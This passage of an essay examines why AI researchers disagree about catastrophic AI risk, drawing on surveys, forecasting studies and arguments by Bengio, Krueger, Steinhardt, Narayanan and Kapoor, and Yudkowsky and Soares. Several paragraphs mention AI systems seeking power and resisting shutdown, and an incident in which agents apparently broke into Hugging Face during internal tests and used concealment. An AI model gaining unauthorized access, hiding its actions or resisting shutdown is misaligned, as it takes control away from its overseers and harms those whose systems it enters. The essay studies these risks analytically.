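- professional skeptics, who make a habit of questioning everything
- people who haven't read the literature
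- people who have only met weak versions of the arguments, or who find a flaw in one route to disaster and dismiss the rest
- people with a conflict of interest or a bias

Yampolskiy sorts 35 objections into six groups and answers most of them in a few sentences. His list of skeptics does not include anyone who has read the best arguments, understood them and still disagrees. He thinks such people are rare, because it is difficult to study the best work on AI risk "and to remain unconvinced". He therefore sees education as the only cure for skepticism.

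The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is a fair test of that prediction. After a median of 80 hours' work, the skeptics could summarize the other side's arguments well, but their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Yampolskiy could reply that most of these skeptics were forecasters, not AI researchers. He could also reply that 80 hours is too little, but then hardly any busy researcher would ever count as educated. Field's survey gives Yampolskiy some support, because the respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. However, the correlations were small, and worry could have led people to read more.

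Another problem is that Yampolskiy defines skeptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", but many people join that community because they are already worried. Skeptics point out that most AI researchers are not worried. He replies that a vote can't settle what is true, and that 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it, but this reasoning applies equally to a consensus among safety researchers.

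Unfamiliarity probably explains why many researchers have no opinion, since most of the people Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment. It does much less to explain the views of LeCun or anyone else who has argued about the subject for years.

### A history of failed promises

David Krueger, who later worked with Field on the interviews about automated research, gave a historical explanation in *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, April 2023). Before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons for their lack of worry were "cultural and historical".

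AI had gone through several cycles of hype and disappointment. By 2012, he writes, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they reproduced human intelligence, and were working on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

If Krueger is right, talk of catastrophe should become more respectable as AI succeeds, even without new arguments. This has largely happened. Selman saw opinion shift once machine perception began to work, and support for Russell's argument grew between 2016 and 2023. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", in which she warned researchers that they were focusing on details and missing the larger problem. Her complaint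 would have made little sense if the field had refused to discuss its fears. Some university researchers are still embarrassed to talk about catastrophe, but this is much less common at frontier labs.

However, researchers who had never felt embarrassed would also have become more worried as powerful AI began to seem closer. The 2022 survey of language researchers might have distinguished between the two explanations, and it found no large group hiding its fears from colleagues.

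After several confident forecasts of human-level AI failed, researchers also had good reason to doubt the next one. But the alignment argument doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives, so Krueger's history explains why researchers neglected it but doesn't justify the neglect.

### Money, careers and discomfort

Yampolskiy compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

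If financial interest explained the disagreement, the people with the most to gain from rapid progress should be the least worried. Yet researchers at frontier labs took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. Financial interest could also encourage worry, since frightening claims may attract investors, but an explanation that fits both worry and calm doesn't predict which researchers will be worried.

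People worried about AI risk have motives too. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results noted that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be some of the most important people in history. The superforecasters, by contrast, would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Meindertsma and Ivanov also look for motives on both sides in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*. Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist whose clients work on AI safety.

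Bengio's account is more informative because he describes his own resistance. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that he read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument about misaligned goals intellectually, but carried on with his research and felt good about it, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures.

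Yoshua Bengio thinks the case for AI risk was hard to accept because it meant questioning the value of his work, and most people want to see themselves as good. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he says he didn't take the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

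This is a clear case of someone who knew an argument, could not fault it and still did not act on it. But Bengio also had a reason to wait, because he still thought human-level AI was far off and would probably work quite differently from current systems, which made safeguards hard to design. If discomfort had been the only obstacle, ChatGPT should have strengthened his resistance, because it made his life's work look more dangerous. More likely, discomfort delayed his change of mind, and new evidence about timing eventually caused it.

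Bengio warns that his current thinking is probably biased too. Researchers who have come to worry about AI risk also tend to describe their old opinions as resistance. A researcher who had gone from worry to calm might describe the worry as panic, and a reader could not tell from either account which opinion was correct.

### Engineers and philosophers

Two researchers can accept the same argument but give it very different weight. In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt (2022) attributes much of the disagreement to two approaches, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. The engineering approach starts with existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to grow. The philosophical approach considers the limit of very advanced systems and uses thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that would turn everything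 into paperclips because making them is its only goal.

People who take either an engineering or a philosophical approach to AI risk expect misaligned objectives to become a bigger problem. The engineers base this on cases like Facebook's recommendation system, while the philosophers base it on general arguments and are more confident that the problem could threaten humanity.

Engineers and philosophers also worry about different failures. An engineer sees an important weakness in a self-driving car that cannot recognize a stop sign covered in snow. A philosopher expects that problem to disappear once the developers collect more pictures of snowy signs, and worries more about cases where nobody can supply the right answer. For example, people may be unable to tell which of two plans from a far more intelligent system is honest.

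Steinhardt's contrast would explain why most conference authors thought Russell's argument pointed to an important problem, while many gave extinction only a small chance. It also fits the adversarial collaboration, where theory rarely persuaded the skeptics but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would shift their views. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps.

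The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues is less favorable. After adjusting for topic, they found that optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Pessimists used only slightly more premises per conclusion, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47 for optimists.

Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results suggested that people who expect a catastrophe give longer arguments because of the position they are defending. No AI has taken over the world, so a skeptic can point to history, while someone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why the future will be different. Bengio complained in 2024 that many arguments for not worrying are intuitions with "no convincing chain of reasoning". But a good record of similar fears coming to nothing is a reason not to worry, even though the argument has only one step.

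Steinhardt thinks engineers and philosophers need each other's approach. Machine learning systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, so an engineer who takes that history seriously should expect future systems to fail in unfamiliar ways. He also thinks philosophers undervalue data, and that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones.

A reader of Steinhardt's next post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, asked whether philosophy had ever made the better predictions. Someone who appears to be Steinhardt replied that machine learning usually mixes 95% empiricism with 5% philosophy, and that he would prefer something closer to half and half. The Hugging Face break-in lends some support to the philosophical approach, because people had predicted from theory alone that agents would find unauthorized access and concealment useful.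 But it did little to settle the disagreement, since LeCun saw the same incident as a failure of basic security.

### AI as normal technology

Other skeptics reject the view of AI that the arguments rely on. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society but object to treating it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence.

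*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that society has many chances to intervene even if capabilities improve quickly, because benefits and harms appear when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. In this account, developers first build a model and then turn it into products. People then have to learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws have to adapt.

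In this picture, recursive self-improvement matters much less. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which superintelligence arrives soon, was surprised that they had barely mentioned self-improvement. They felt he talked past them in his reply. They also believe that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

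Narayanan and Kapoor add that contradictory worldviews can each "seem tautological" to the people who hold them. This is a good explanation of how the basic arguments can seem obvious to one researcher and obviously wrong to another. If it is right, informed people should mostly agree about current facts and disagree about what will happen and why.

Koçak and colleagues found roughly that pattern. Current facts made up 39% of the premises in arguments about existential risk but only 19% of the underlying conflicts. They summarize the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artifact that its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see a process that can exceed its makers' foresight.

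OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, which is evidence against the claim that harm comes with deployment. The break-in happened before the slow processes of finding customers and changing laws could restrain the agents. Internal use is arguably a form of deployment, but it skips most of the stages that are supposed to provide time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that chips, factories and the rest of the economy would constrain the system.

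"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction turned out to be wrong, that would weaken the paper's view of how far AI can surpass people, though society might still adopt the technology slowly.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the critique's author admits to wanting this too. Many comforting beliefs are correct, so this explanation does not identify a mistake in the essay.

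### An immature science

The split among experts may also reflect how little anyone understands about AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, two warn of disaster and one dismisses the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic.

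Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a scientific field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Nobody could have built a nuclear bomb without understanding how it worked, so physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were not close to building one. But AI companies train systems without understanding their inner workings, so they could produce something dangerous before they agree on what it is.

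The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison because its scientists would have agreed about the effects of using finished weapons, while Bengio and LeCun disagree about machines that nobody has built. The debate among physicists in 1939 is a closer match. Bengio quotes Leo Szilárd's recollection that Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilárd thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. The first atomic bomb exploded six years later. This example supports the warning that experts, even in physics, can still disagree shortly before a dangerous technology works, so their disagreement is not a sign of safety.

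Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement among experts does not prove their thesis. If the science is too immature to show that superintelligence would be safe, it may also be too immature to show that superintelligence would kill everyone, which is a problem for confident people on both sides. Until the science matures, the right course of action depends partly on who has the burden of proof.

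### What disagreement should do to confidence

Suppose two friends are splitting a restaurant bill evenly, and each works out the share in their head. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have the same information and are equally good at arithmetic, so each should probably become less confident until they check. Philosophers call people like this epistemic peers.

According to PhilPapers, the most prominent conciliatory view is that peers who disagree should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own and split the difference. Defenders of steadfast views reply that it can be rational to keep your opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the subject "a mere infant" compared with other topics it covers, so there is no settled theory to apply to AI.

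Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* notes that conciliation could make beliefs change with other people's opinions instead of the evidence. Because disagreement is so common, conciliation could also lead to doubt about almost everything. And a conciliationist who met a peer who rejected conciliation would apparently have to abandon it.

It is unclear how the two groups would split the difference on AI risk. The midpoint between their final estimates, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. If the estimates are expressed as odds, 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, the midpoint on a multiplicative scale is about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. With either method, the concerned group would have to at least halve its estimate and the skeptics would have to multiply theirs by 14 or more, and neither group made a change that large.

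A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain the disagreement. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes it, people cannot disagree if they are perfectly rational, share the same starting beliefs, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates and rationality. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had different starting beliefs. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

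These starting points led the two groups to very different forecasts, even though they had similar expectations about technology. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

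Stubbornness of this kind also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

The two sides may also not have regarded each other as peers. The superforecasters had better forecasting records and the specialists knew more about AI, so each side had a reason to discount the other. Both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds, so people seem willing to defer, but mostly to those they already trust.

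Disagreement should change extreme estimates the most. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at one in 100 million, then accepts a 1% chance that Bengio's side is right and the true figure is 5%. Their estimate rises 50,000-fold, to about one in 2,000. Someone who starts at 5% and accepts a 1% chance that the risk is practically zero falls only to 4.95%. Very high estimates can also change considerably. Someone at 99% who accepts a 10% chance that the skeptics are right falls to about 89%.

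The number of people on each side is a poor guide to how much to change one's view. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) points out that people do not always form their opinions independently. If a hundred researchers are unworried because they assume that somebody else has checked the arguments, as Krueger once did, their opinions provide little more evidence than one person's would.

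### Whose expertise counts

Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers are often the wrong experts on AI risk, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. His argument is partly right, and Bengio likewise says that estimating these risks requires a background in several subjects, not just AI.

The opinions of people who train models deserve more weight on some premises than on others. They know most about what current systems can do, how often training produces the wrong behavior, and whether a proposed fix is likely to work, because they have tried such things many times. They have no comparable experience of how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or of systems much more intelligent than their makers.

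People who are skilled at building AI have not always been good at forecasting even its technical progress. Bengio writes that most AI researchers, including himself, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away. People who forecast the technology well can also be wrong about its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, with "eerily accurate" predictions in 2021 about the technology, but say that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction.

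Safety specialists know the arguments for AI risk best, but their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments are sound, because belief in them affects who becomes a specialist. Similarly, most people who have studied astrology for years believe in it, largely because those who don't tend to stop. This does not mean the two subjects are equally sound.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly says that surface appearances are useful "only to a point". This is sensible advice for anyone with time to follow it, but other able people have evaluated the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. A reader who finds the answer easy should wonder what those people saw differently.

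### Weak arguments and arguments that are not obvious

An argument can be correct, short and still hard to accept. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three. When a magazine columnist explained this in 1990, many readers with doctorates wrote to say she was wrong. Her argument was sound, even though the answer was not obvious to many people with the right training.

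Anyone who doubts the columnist can check by playing the game a few hundred times and counting the wins. Krueger points out that no safe experiment can show for certain whether an AI system would kill everyone, so someone who is wrong about the risk, in either direction, could stay wrong for a long time.

The number of arguments for AI risk does little to settle the disagreement. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) treats the growing variety of arguments for one conclusion as weak evidence against their quality, because weak arguments are easy to invent and a single strong one would be enough. But the arguments may describe different routes to the same danger, so that refuting one would not refute the others.

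A claim is obvious if people see that it is true once they understand it. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration understood the case for an AI catastrophe this century and still rejected it after weeks of work, so its conclusion is not obvious in this sense. They did expect very capable AI, but they doubted that many systems would develop goals leading to human extinction, that killing everyone would become easy, and that society would fail to respond in time.
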